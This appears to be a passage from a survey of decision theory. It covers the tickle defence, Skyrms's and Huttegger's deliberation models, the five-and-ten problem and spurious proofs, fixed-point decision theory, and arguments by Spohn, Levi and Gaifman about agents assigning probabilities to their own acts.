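Khan illustrates this with an imaginary gene that causes lung cancer and also makes people enjoy cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A naive evidential reasoner doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. But if the gene leads to smoking only through the desire to smoke, someone who has noticed the desire may as well smoke, because smoking would give them no further evidence of the gene.

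Jeffrey's version works without a common cause. He argued that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then the act gives them no new information about the past.

Lewis conceded that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are, or whose choices depend partly on other things. Huttegger answers that we should compare theories at their best, and that causal decision theory also requires a lot of self-knowledge and judgement.

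Soares and Fallenstein present the share-trading case as a counterexample to Eells's defence, but their calculation leaves out what the agent could learn from its own inclinations. An agent already sure it would pay would also be sure there was no scandal, so it would see nothing to gain by paying.

### Skyrms's objection: deliberation can stall

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Skyrms modelled this process, but in his model it often stopped too early.

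Let q be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and let the *gap* be the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box minus its probability given that the agent takes both. Taking one box has the higher evidential value when 1,000,000 times the gap is more than 1,000, or equivalently when the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the agent shifts its choice probabilities towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and that the gap closes smoothly as q approaches 0 or 1. The second assumption is his version of Eells's idea that self-knowledge removes the evidence an act provides.

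Suppose the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the agent's probability of taking both boxes. When the agent is evenly undecided, the gap is 0.8, so taking one box looks much better and q falls. The gap then narrows, and at q ≈ 0.0003 it reaches 0.001, where the two acts look equally good. If q drops any lower, taking both boxes looks better and q rises again, so this equilibrium is attracting. A second equilibrium, at q ≈ 0.9997, is repelling. Only an agent that starts more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of doing so. Every other agent that starts out undecided ends up almost certain of taking one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

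Eells replied with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, which pushes them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of an agent's beliefs and desires about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. It also isn't clear that the urgency would lead the agent to take both boxes.

### Huttegger's reply

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends only on q, so it can't close unless the agent becomes certain of an act. But an agent might finish learning about itself while still undecided. Huttegger therefore treats the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both boxes as separate quantities. They move towards each other throughout deliberation, however q changes, and stay equal once they meet.

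In the simpler of his two models, the probabilities of the million given each act always add up to 1. An undecided agent might start with 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both. One box looks better, so q falls at first, as it did for Skyrms, while the two probabilities converge. When they reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, the acts are equally good, but the agent still has a little to learn about itself. The gap then drops below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and q climbs to 1. The point q = 1 is the only attracting resting point, and every undecided agent reaches it.

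In this model, the agent ends up assigning probability 1/2 to the million being there, which is an odd belief for an agent about to take both boxes. This happens because the model requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. In Huttegger's second model, they vary independently. The agent again always ends up taking both boxes, but its final belief about the million depends on further assumptions. Under one plausible set of assumptions, it becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

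The argument for the new assumption is that an agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because two acts have the same value. If its choice would still be evidence about the box, it may still have something to learn. Skyrms's resting point is also unstable on this view, because any further narrowing of the gap makes the agent lean towards taking both boxes.

Huttegger allows an exception for agents that doubt their own *integrity*. An agent has integrity, in his sense, if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts. An agent that doubts this may think that hidden factors will influence what it finally does, and that the predictor knows about them. No amount of reflection will then close the gap completely, and the agent may end up taking one box. With Newcomb's usual prizes, very little doubt is enough, because a remaining gap of 0.002 still makes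 one box worth $1,000 more than both. So when the prizes are this unequal, Huttegger's result holds only for agents with near-perfect self-knowledge. He adds that a causal reasoner with the same doubts will take both boxes, but without believing that its reasons alone settle what it does.

### Beyond Newcomb's problem

Taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, so any process that makes the contents independent of the act will favour taking both. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that the tickle defence works only for problems like this, where the rational act is better in every state.

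Khan shows what happens to Huttegger's method in Death in Damascus, where neither act is better in every state. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays in Damascus, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent flees there. With survival worth 10 and the journey costing 1:

V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

The two are equal when x + y = 0.9. Khan thinks x and y most plausibly converge by meeting halfway, since the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then never changes. The agent ends up certain of staying if the sum starts above 0.9 and certain of fleeing if it starts below. If Death's predictions are 99% accurate for either city, the sum is 1 and the agent stays. A causal reasoner who deliberates about the same problem ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing near 0.45. An evidential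 reasoner could reach that point too, but only if x and y converged in some other way and at exactly the right speed.

Khan turns this into a general test for problems with two acts and two states. If the two acts can have equal value when the state is independent of the act, the details of deliberation can change the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the acts can't have equal value under that condition, because taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. Equal value is possible in Death in Damascus and in problems with the same structure, such as the Psychopath Button, where the agent would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths but believes only a psychopath would press it.

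The friendly predictor example also fails the test, since A and B are equally good if B is full with probability 1/3 whichever box the agent takes. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent is 90% sure of taking A. The probability that B is full is then 0.1 given A and 0.9 given B. If these two probabilities converge halfway, at 0.5, B is worth more throughout and the agent takes it. But they could instead converge to the agent's overall probability that B is full, 0.18. A is then worth $82 and B $36. If the agent gains this self-knowledge before its choice probabilities have moved far, it takes A. The tickle defence makes an evidential reasoner think more like a causal one, so it can bring back the dependence on starting beliefs that evidential reasoning had removed.

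If the agent is instead certain that the predictor never errs, it gives probability zero to taking one box after the predictor foresaw the other. If deliberation raised that probability, a bookmaker could exploit the agent by buying a bet on such an error for nothing and later selling it back at a positive price. The evidential values therefore stay at $100 and $200 while the agent is undecided. Skyrms used a friendly predictor of this kind to prove that no coherent, continuous process of deliberation can make the two theories agree in every problem.

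### Acts the agent is sure it will not take

Evidential values are defined only for acts the agent thinks it might do, since the probability of a state given any other act is zero divided by zero. An agent that is certain of taking A therefore has no reason, under the theory, to reconsider.

If the agent is slightly unsure what it will do, the division is possible, but the result depends on why the agent might do the unlikely act. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to do something second-best and would do the best thing only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it does the best thing, it has been damaged and would pay a good deal to have someone reset it. The best act can therefore look worse than the second-best one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a similar example of an agent that always takes the left-hand path because it would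 go right only if it malfunctioned. They argue that something has gone wrong if the agent goes left because of that reasoning.

The same thing can happen with the friendly predictor. Suppose an agent is almost certain it will take A, and thinks that if it took B, the cause would probably be a last-second fault that no predictor could foresee. If g is the probability of such a fault given that it takes B, then B is worth 200(1 − g). If g is more than 1/2, A looks better, so the agent takes it. Its belief about B is an *off-path belief*, a belief about what would follow from an act it never takes, so experience never corrects it. Evidential reasoning leads to B only if the agent thinks taking B would be an ordinary, predictable choice.

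### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason by proof run into similar trouble, even without a predictor. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of the program that gives it whichever note it picks. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

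The explanation relies on a result in logic, Löb's theorem, about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. Take any statement P. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
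2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own formal system can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only facts about the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
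7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because longer searches make the proof available. People also make strange predictions about acts they would never do, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but these are harmless when they are about the worse option.

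By design, the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent could instead accept a proof in favour of either note, but then the order of its search matters. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the argument works only if the agent knows enough about that order to be sure it would find the spurious proof before an honest one. Otherwise the same reasoning would also prove that it takes the $10, which is a contradiction. Looking for short proofs first gives the right answer in this simple case, but if the payment program is harder to analyse, honest proofs get longer while spurious ones hardly do. An outsider could also supply the spurious proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that fails because a malicious proof searcher gives it a proof that is valid but spurious.

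Ordinary uncertainty does not help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument conditional on facing it.

### Forced exploration and acting against a proof

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take every act, at moments it can't predict. It then never becomes certain that it won't take the $10, and if it faces similar choices often enough, it learns what taking the $10 pays. If the agent could predict these moments, it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

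The drawback is that exploring shows the agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an excellent judge of character interviews a candidate for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might go unforeseen and pay well, but a candidate disposed to steal wouldn't get the job. With the friendly predictor, exploring can instead make an action look worse than it would be as a habit. If the predictor foresees the agent's habits but not its experiments, an agent that normally takes A and tries B at random will find B empty each time and conclude that A is the better box. A hostile party can also exploit exploration. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions a troll who fools learning agents by punishing them whenever they explore.

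The other remedy, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take a given note, and if it can, it takes that note immediately. That would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the agent's logic is sound, no such proof exists. This blocks the spurious argument, which relies on a proof that the agent won't take the $10 to conclude that taking it pays nothing.

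Some simple agents go through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only order that guarantees these agents the best choice, whatever the real payoffs are, starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it won't take an act, it could also prove that taking it would pay the maximum, and it would then take it.

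Playing chicken has drawbacks too. The agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and Benson-Tilsen doubts whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The proof also assumes that the agent has an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. The rule is harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Their version is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. In one leading framework, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, which leaves the agent almost as sure as before that it won't take the action.

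## Fixed-point decision theory: choose the best self-consistent belief

In fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent starts with a view about what would happen if it held each possible set of probabilities. It works out which sets would come true if it held them, and adopts whichever of those has the highest expected utility. It has no starting probability of taking box A, so it can't start on the wrong side of 2/3. Abram Demski set out the theory in *FixDT* (2023) and credited the ideas first to Scott Garrabrant, who also named it.

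Demski's first example is magic that works only for people who believe in it. An agent with ordinary beliefs is stuck with whichever belief about the magic it happens to hold, because either one keeps coming true. AlexMennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, also credits the idea to Garrabrant and gives a more everyday example. A patient takes a pill she knows is a placebo, and it works if she believes it will. She may as well believe it, since she will then be right and get better. Economists use a similar rule, called preferred personal equilibrium, for people whose tastes depend on what they expected to do.

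### The two constraints

Let p be a probability distribution over everything the agent is unsure about, including its own acts. The agent estimates its response map with a map b, which takes each p to the distribution the agent thinks would be accurate if it held p. Ordinary beliefs are the special case in which b returns the same distribution for every p, because nothing depends on what the agent thinks.

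FixDT has two rules:

- Epistemic constraint: the agent must settle on a p for which b(p) = p.
- Instrumental constraint: of all such p, it must choose one that maximises Σ p(w) × u(w).

The sum runs over the ways w that the world could be, and u(w) is the value of each.

With the friendly predictor, certainty of A is worth $100 and certainty of B is worth $200. The balance at 2/3 is worth about $133 if the predictor foresees how the agent will break the tie, and about $67 if it doesn't. FixDT therefore selects certainty of B.

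Evidential decision theory gives the same answer unless the agent is already certain of A, in which case the theory can't assign a value to B. FixDT still assigns B a value because certainty of B is itself a complete set of probabilities, and the agent compares the value of being certain of B with the value of being certain of A.

An agent might instead drop the requirement that its beliefs be accurate and hold whichever belief would have the best results. AlexMennen replies that an agent can't do this knowingly. Suppose a student who gives herself a 30% chance of passing an exam gets frightened, studies hard, and ends up with a 90% chance. If she adopts the 30% belief to get the 90% chance, she really expects to pass, so she isn't frightened and doesn't study. This reply assumes that the outcome depends on the belief she acts on. It is weaker if the outcome depends on something she can set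 separately, such as a published forecast.

### When a fixed point exists

The agent can't choose the best fixed point if no fixed point exists. Demski's example is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2". If the agent gives the sentence a probability below 1/2, the sentence is true and should have had probability 1. If the agent gives it 1/2 or more, the sentence is false and should have had probability 0. The map from the agent's probability to the correct one jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so it has no fixed point.

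Demski's remedy is to require b to be continuous. For a single probability, continuity guarantees a fixed point by the argument that economists used in the 1950s. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many probabilities at once. By this theorem, a continuous map from a set to itself has a fixed point if the set has no dents or holes, includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. The set of probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes meets these conditions.

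Suppose the map b for the self-referring sentence falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the agent's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The fixed point is then 0.5. The truth of the sentence changes abruptly at 0.5, but b describes how the agent forms beliefs, and Demski treats continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. For example, an agent can't respond differently to probabilities of 0.4999 and 0.5001 if it can't tell them apart.

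This fixed point strongly repels nearby beliefs. The map sends 0.501 to 0.45, then to 1, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0. An agent that applied the map repeatedly would therefore never find the fixed point unless it started there. Demski explains that a FixDT agent has to use an exhaustive search or another method that is sure to find a fixed point. He could avoid the search by allowing only maps that bring every pair of beliefs closer together, since repeated application of such a map always converges. But each such map has only one fixed point, so the agent would have nothing to choose.

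Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point without removing the jump. At the jump, the map returns every value between 0 and 1, and a belief counts as a fixed point if it is one of the values the map returns for it. For the self-referring sentence, 1/2 is such a belief. *When wishful thinking works* suggests interpreting the agent's actual probability as 1/2 plus a tiny random error that the agent can't detect. The sentence is then true about half the time, so 1/2 is nearly accurate. Returning the whole range at the jump also gives the friendly predictor's map a fixed point at 2/3, without any assumption about how the agent breaks ties, and gives Death in Damascus its only fixed point.

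### Acts as beliefs that come true

So far, the agent has first chosen a belief and then used it to choose an act. Demski merges these two decisions by letting the act follow directly from the belief. For example, an engineer could wire a robot's motor to run whenever the robot assigns a probability above 3/4 to the motor running. "The motor will run" and "the motor won't run" are then both self-consistent beliefs, and by choosing one, the robot decides whether to run the motor.

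On this view, the theory needs only parts of the world that respond to the agent's probabilities, not a special category of acts. Demski compares his fingers, which respond to what he expects them to type, to troops who respond to where their general expects them to go.

If the robot's arm copies its choice probabilities, every choice probability is a fixed point. AlexMennen points out that choosing the best of them is then the same as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. With a friendly predictor that is never wrong, taking A with probability p is worth 100p + 200(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0, so the agent still takes B.

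Merging the two decisions matters more in Newcomb's problem. If the agent settles its beliefs first and then applies the causal rule, it takes both boxes whatever it believes, so taking both is the only fixed point. If the agent instead acts as it believes it will, taking one box is also a fixed point. With a reliable predictor, that fixed point is the most valuable, so the agent takes one box. FixDT therefore doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential reasoners until someone specifies how the agent's beliefs lead to its acts.

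An earlier post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, reaches a similar view from Löb's theorem, the result behind the five-and-ten problem. An agent that believes "if I believe X, then X is true" must eventually believe X. But someone might accept that conditional both for "I am competent" and for "I am incompetent", since self-confidence encourages people to improve and self-doubt discourages them. A reasoner that had proved both statements would contradict itself. The post instead describes an agent that holds probabilities and is still working out what follows from its beliefs. Until it finishes, it can choose between such beliefs, and should choose the most effective one.

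The post also concludes that *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement, shouldn't exist in an agent that predicts itself well enough. Commenters objected that a person can know what they will do and still wish they would do something else. One described a person as two agents, one that writes blog posts and one that likes lying in bed. The objection seems right, because accurate self-prediction guarantees a fixed point but not the best one. For example, a person who correctly predicts that they will have a lazy afternoon is at a fixed point.

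In games, the rule gives a player a reason to choose at random, because if the other players know her strategy, changing her beliefs about her own act also changes their beliefs and acts. The rule can also select an equilibrium. In the restaurant game from Skyrms's theory, suppose Bob makes his best reply to Ann's probabilities and Ann knows this. She then chooses the Indian restaurant, which is her best fixed point, and Bob joins her. If both follow the rule, their best fixed points differ, since Ann's is the Indian restaurant and Bob's is the French one. AlexMennen says the outcome is unclear without an account of what would happen if only one of them chose differently.

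### Combining maps

An agent that is unsure how the world responds to its beliefs can average several maps, giving each a weight:

b(p) = w₁ × b₁(p) + w₂ × b₂(p)

Averaging maps can combine what each one gets right, whereas averaging ordinary probability distributions produces a compromise between them. In Demski's example, the first map contains only the information that event E has probability 1/5. It adjusts any probability distribution to give E that probability, changing as little else as possible. The second contains only the information that E and another event, F, either both happen or both fail to happen, and it removes every other possibility. Neither map changes a belief in which E and F both have probability 1/5 and always occur together, so that belief is a fixed point of the average whatever the weights.

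There is another fixed point when the weights are equal, although Demski says there are no others. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to both events happening, 0.4 to F alone and 0 to everything else. The first map changes 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, the second changes them to 1 and 0, and the average is 0.6 and 0.4 again. An agent that wanted both events to happen would choose this belief over the correct one, even though neither map alone leaves it unchanged. Restricting the choice to attracting fixed points would exclude it. It is a fixed point only because it gives zero probability to the case where neither event happens, and nearby beliefs that give that case some probability move away from it.

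### Learning what the agent controls

If a designer has to tell the robot that its motor responds to its beliefs, the robot still has a list of acts under another name. Demski wants the robot to discover this connection for itself, but doubts that it can. He presents his reasons as a sketch, not a proof.

The agent never sees its true response map, only what happens under the beliefs it actually holds. Demski imagines a learner modelled on Garrabrant induction, a method in which imaginary traders bet on statements, the market prices serve as probabilities, and successful traders gain influence. Similarly, a candidate map gains weight if it pulled the agent's probability towards what then happened. For example, if the agent assigns an event probability 1/2, a map assigns it 1/3, and the event doesn't happen, that map gains weight.

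Now suppose the true map has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the agent's only other hypothesis is a false map that pulls every belief halfway to the bad one:

b_false(p) = ½ × p + ½ × p_bad

If the false map has enough weight, the average no longer has the good fixed point or anything close to it. The agent settles on the bad fixed point, where both maps make the same correct prediction, so the false map's weight never falls.

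With the friendly predictor, certainty of A is the bad fixed point. Suppose that under the true map the agent takes whichever box looks better, and that the true and false maps start with equal weight. Certainty of B is then no longer a fixed point of the average. The best available fixed point is a 1/3 probability of taking A. The agent adopts this belief and then always takes B. The true map predicted this, while the false map gave A a probability of 2/3, so the true map gains weight. But if the false map starts with more than 80% of the weight, certainty of A is the only fixed point. The agent then takes A every time and collects $100, and the weights never change because both maps predicted A.

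The false map's prediction about B is an off-path belief. Demski compares it to a known weakness of *futarchy*, a proposal to make decisions by betting on the results of each option. A trader with enough money can bet that an option would be disastrous. Nobody then takes that option, so the market cancels the bets and returns the trader's money, and the prediction is never tested.

### Attracting and repelling points

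Demski is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. Suppose a motor runs with probability f(x) when the agent gives probability x to its running, where:

f(x) = ½ + ½ × ∛(2x − 1)

This map has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the agent is 90% sure that the motor will run, it runs about 96% of the time, so the evidence favours hypotheses that move the agent closer to certainty. If the agent is 51% sure, the motor runs about 64% of the time, and the evidence counts against hypotheses that would keep the agent near 1/2. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting and therefore seem learnable, while the one at 1/2 is repelling and seems unlearnable.

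However, attraction helps only once the agent's beliefs get close to the attracting point. In the friendly predictor example, certainty of B is an attracting point, but an agent that gives the false map 90% of the weight never reaches it.

The formula comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *FixDT* and saw no problem with learning only the attracting points. Kosoy sketched how an agent could do this over many rounds. The agent watches two switches, each either up or down. Its beliefs control one switch in the way f describes, and a fair coin flip sets the other. The agent doesn't know which is which and gives each possibility a weight of 1/2.

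In the first round, the average map for the left switch is ½f(x) + ¼. Its attracting fixed points are about 0.32 and 0.68, so the agent can already choose between them. If it chooses 0.68 for "up" and does control that switch, the switch goes up about 85% of the time. A switch set by a fair coin would go up only 50% of the time, so the agent soon learns that it controls the switch. Once it is 99% sure, the attracting fixed points are about 0.01 and 0.99, which give it almost full control.

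The sketch fails if the switch responds in a different way:

g(x) = ½ + ½ × (2x − 1)³

The two certainties are still fixed points of g, but they now repel, and 1/2 attracts. If the agent has any doubt about which switch it controls, 1/2 is the only fixed point of its average map, so it has no other fixed point to choose. At 1/2, the switch it controls behaves exactly like a coin, so the agent never finds out which switch that is. Kosoy's positive result also depends on a short list of hypotheses, none of them like Demski's false map, which agrees with the truth wherever the agent ends up.

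### When the best fixed point repels

Learning only attracting points is a serious limitation if the best fixed point is a repelling one. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its forecasts affect depositors, so it follows FixDT. Of the forecasts it expects to come true, it publishes the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. A forecast of zero runs would come true, but it is a repelling point. If the network forecasts 100 runs, it sees 105, so it next forecasts 105 and sees about 110.

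Demski considers two repairs, both based on *active inference*, the theory that the brain acts by predicting its own movements and making those predictions come true. In this theory, the predictions are biased towards success, and each repair adds this bias in a different place.

The first repair changes the *actuator*, the motor or arm that carries out the belief. If the arm copies the agent's probabilities exactly, every probability is a fixed point, but beliefs don't move toward any of them. Suppose that, with the friendly predictor, the arm instead takes A with probability 0.9p when the agent believes it will take A with probability p. Certainty of B is then the only fixed point, and every other belief moves toward it. The agent can no longer learn to take A, but it has no reason to, because B is better. Demski objects that someone has to build the knowledge that B is better into the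 arm. The more the arm corrects the agent, the more of the decision it makes, and it might as well choose the best act itself, which would be ordinary decision theory with the arm as the agent.

The second repair biases the agent's own probabilities. The network's executives tell reporters to publish 10% less than their honest forecast. If reporters expect 100 runs, they publish 90 and see about 95. The next week they publish 85 and see about 89, so the number of runs falls. Demski doubts that the published figures still count as probabilities, since nobody is trying to make them accurate. Viewers may also notice the bias and correct for it, and then the number of runs starts rising again. Whether the repair works depends on how the world detects the agent's beliefs, which FixDT doesn't specify.

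*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) also objects to FixDT's search, because identifying every fixed point in order to choose the best one is a great deal of work for every act. It also rejects how active inference represents a goal, which is by fixing the goal's probability artificially high. In its example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and 4% if she doesn't. She is initially 25% likely to train, so her chance of winning is 12%. If she fixes her belief in winning at 28%, her other beliefs become consistent with it when she is 75% likely to train. But she ought to train for certain, and if she fixes her belief in winning above 36%, no probability of training makes her beliefs consistent.

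The post's alternative is very slight upward pressure on her belief that she will win. Evidence fixes the 36% and the 4%, but not her probability of training, because any value would come true. That probability therefore rises, possibly to certainty, while her other beliefs stay accurate. But according to the post, such an agent might get stuck, since it can't jump to a distant fixed point as a FixDT agent can. With the friendly predictor, an agent that is certain of A and then takes the better-looking box is at an attracting point, so slight pressure wouldn't move it.

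Exploration might also help an agent find repelling fixed points. One commenter on FixDT argued that an agent can locate such a point from outside. If its beliefs move down from 40% and up from 60%, a fixed point must lie between the two, and the agent can approach it by reversing its usual steps. The commenter also thought that missing some fixed points was no great failing, because if some bizarre combination of actions would create utopia, nobody would find that out either.

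Demski accepted the comparison with the handstand, provided the agent would never try it. But he replied that an agent obeying the epistemic constraint can't test a fixed point it doesn't already believe in. He added that a trader could hold the market at a repelling point only by knowing exactly where it was. Even then, the trader would make no reliable profit and eventually go broke. The commenter answered that if the agent did hold such a belief, every map that ruled it out would make a wrong prediction and lose weight.

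The commenter is right about repelling points in the middle of the range, provided that the true map is among the agent's hypotheses and the false ones have little weight. The average map then has a fixed point nearby, and if the agent settles there, the true map predicts better than the others and gains weight. This can fail for repelling points at 0 and 1. If a motor responds as g describes, and the agent gives even a 1% weight to the hypothesis that the motor behaves like a fair coin, the average map has no fixed point near 0 or 1. The agent therefore can't adopt the belief that would prove the coin hypothesis wrong, and it never learns to turn the motor reliably on or off.

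## The view that agents should not assign probabilities to their own options

Skyrms's deliberators, evidential reasoners and FixDT agents all assign probabilities to what they are about to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think agents shouldn't assign these probabilities, and without them the feedback loop between belief and choice can't start.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak and a strong version of Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. On the weak version, a deliberating agent can't be certain that it will or won't take an option. On the strong version, it assigns no probability to any option. Only the strong version would stop the loop between the agent's beliefs and its choices, because the weak one still lets the agent assign an option a probability of 0.8.

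Levi applies the ban only to the choice the agent is making now, and extending it to later choices would be hard. In an example from Rabinowicz, player X can stop a game, which pays both players 9, or pass the move to Y. Y can stop, which pays both 0, or pass the move back to X, who then picks 0 or 10 for each of them. X has a good reason to pass at the start only if X expects to pick 10 at the end.

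### Spohn's two arguments

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that an agent's probabilities for its own acts would not affect what it chooses. The agent compares its options by what it thinks each would lead to and how much it likes those results, then takes the one it likes most. Nobody could infer these probabilities from its choices, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing them to the agent.

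His other argument is about betting. If someone will pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, decision theorists usually say that their probability for rain is 0.45. This inference doesn't work for bets on the bettor's own acts, because the bettor can make the bet come true. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4 units and is offered a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A. The agent should buy the ticket and do A, since it gains 5 from the bet and loses only 4 by giving up B. If the ticket instead costs 4 and pays 6, the agent should refuse it, since the gain is only 2. The odds are the same in both cases, so the agent's willingness to bet doesn't reveal a probability.

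People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn interprets this as a forecast that circumstances that would make shorts the best choice, such as warm weather or a large cash offer, are very unlikely. Once the speaker has to decide what to wear, the remark is out of place.

### Levi: predicting an act closes it as an option

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) restates an argument from Levi's 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*. The argument's first premise is that an agent can choose only between acts that it regards as serious possibilities. If the agent is certain that it won't do b, b is no longer one of its options.

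Suppose the agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if it does a. The agent can combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket. At any price up to $100, buying the ticket and doing a is at least as good as every other combination, so the agent should be willing to pay the full $100. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do a, so b is not an option. The same argument removes every inferior act, so the principles of rational choice never have any options to rule out.

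Levi doesn't think this result is contradictory. But he thinks a theory of rational choice should sometimes rule out things an agent could do, so he gives up assigning probabilities to the agent's own options. An agent could still attach numbers to its options without using them to bet or calculate expected values, but Levi calls such numbers "a useless epiphenomenon".

### Gaifman: reasons that refer to the choice itself

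Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches the same conclusion from the logic of self-reference. The Liar sentence, "this sentence is false", leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. The Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", can be called either without contradiction, but any attempt to find out whether it is true is circular. Gaifman regards the two sentences as equally faulty.

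He gives each a counterpart in decision theory. Adam can take one box containing $10, or that box and another that also contains $10. If he is promised $100 for choosing irrationally, he can't aim for the bonus, because any choice he expects to earn it is rational and so forfeits it. If he is promised $100 for choosing rationally, he takes both boxes and gets the bonus, but the bonus can't give him an extra reason to take both. For example, paying $11 to have the second box opened would be irrational, so he would lose the bonus.

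Predictions can create similar circles. Eve is thinking of lending a friend money. Cassandra, a forecaster with an excellent record, advises her not to but predicts that she will. In Gaifman's figures, Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, which makes the loan a bad idea. Refusing would falsify Cassandra's prediction and lower her weight to 0.7, which makes the loan a good idea. Lending would then confirm the prediction and make the loan a bad idea again. Jonah, by contrast, gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Taking the advice confirms his expertise, which seems to be another reason to take it.

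Gaifman's *acyclicity principle* blocks both circles. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for an act may refer to its options but not to its choosing one of them. An estimate of how likely the agent is to choose A refers to its choosing, so it can't be a reason for or against A. Gaifman makes an exception for acts that send a signal to other people, such as going to the airport to show a friend that one chose to come.

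The friendly predictor case resembles the Jonah case. An agent who reasons "I will probably take A, so A is probably full, so I should take A" is using the choice of A as a reason for choosing A. The matching argument for B leads to a better prize but is circular in the same way, so the principle rules out both arguments.

### Replies to the arguments

Rabinowicz answers that even if choice probabilities were useless, an agent would have no reason to discard them. If it had good evidence yesterday that it would choose A, it still has that evidence when it starts deliberating. The probabilities may also be useful in two ways. They let an agent save time by giving little thought to an unattractive option it is unlikely to take, and changes in them explain why people go back and forth in Death in Damascus. Spohn replied privately that both uses belong to a theory of how deliberation proceeds,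 and that decision theory is not such a theory.

James Joyce's reply doesn't depend on how deliberation proceeds. In 2002 he thought that beliefs about one's own acts help to cause the acts but play no part in justifying them. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives them a larger role, using a case by Andy Egan. An agent is considering shooting a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot but makes them miss. The agent starts with a 30% probability of having the lesion and a 28% probability of shooting, so shooting is worth 4. But if the agent were certain that it would shoot, its probability of having the lesion would be 75% and shooting would be worth −5. Like Skyrms, Joyce argues that an agent should take its own inclinations into account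 before it acts, if they are evidence about what its acts would cause. This directly answers Spohn's claim that choice probabilities have no use.

The betting arguments are weaker than they look. Rabinowicz points out that Spohn's agent should buy the ticket only if it is sure it will then do *A*. It can be sure of that if it is certain of its own rationality, but the weak thesis rules out such certainty for an agent that can work out which act is rational. He also objects that Levi's agent may not want the ticket on its own, even if it wants to buy the ticket and do *a*. In the same way, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Levi answers that the agent chooses the bet and the act together, so it has no doubt about the act.

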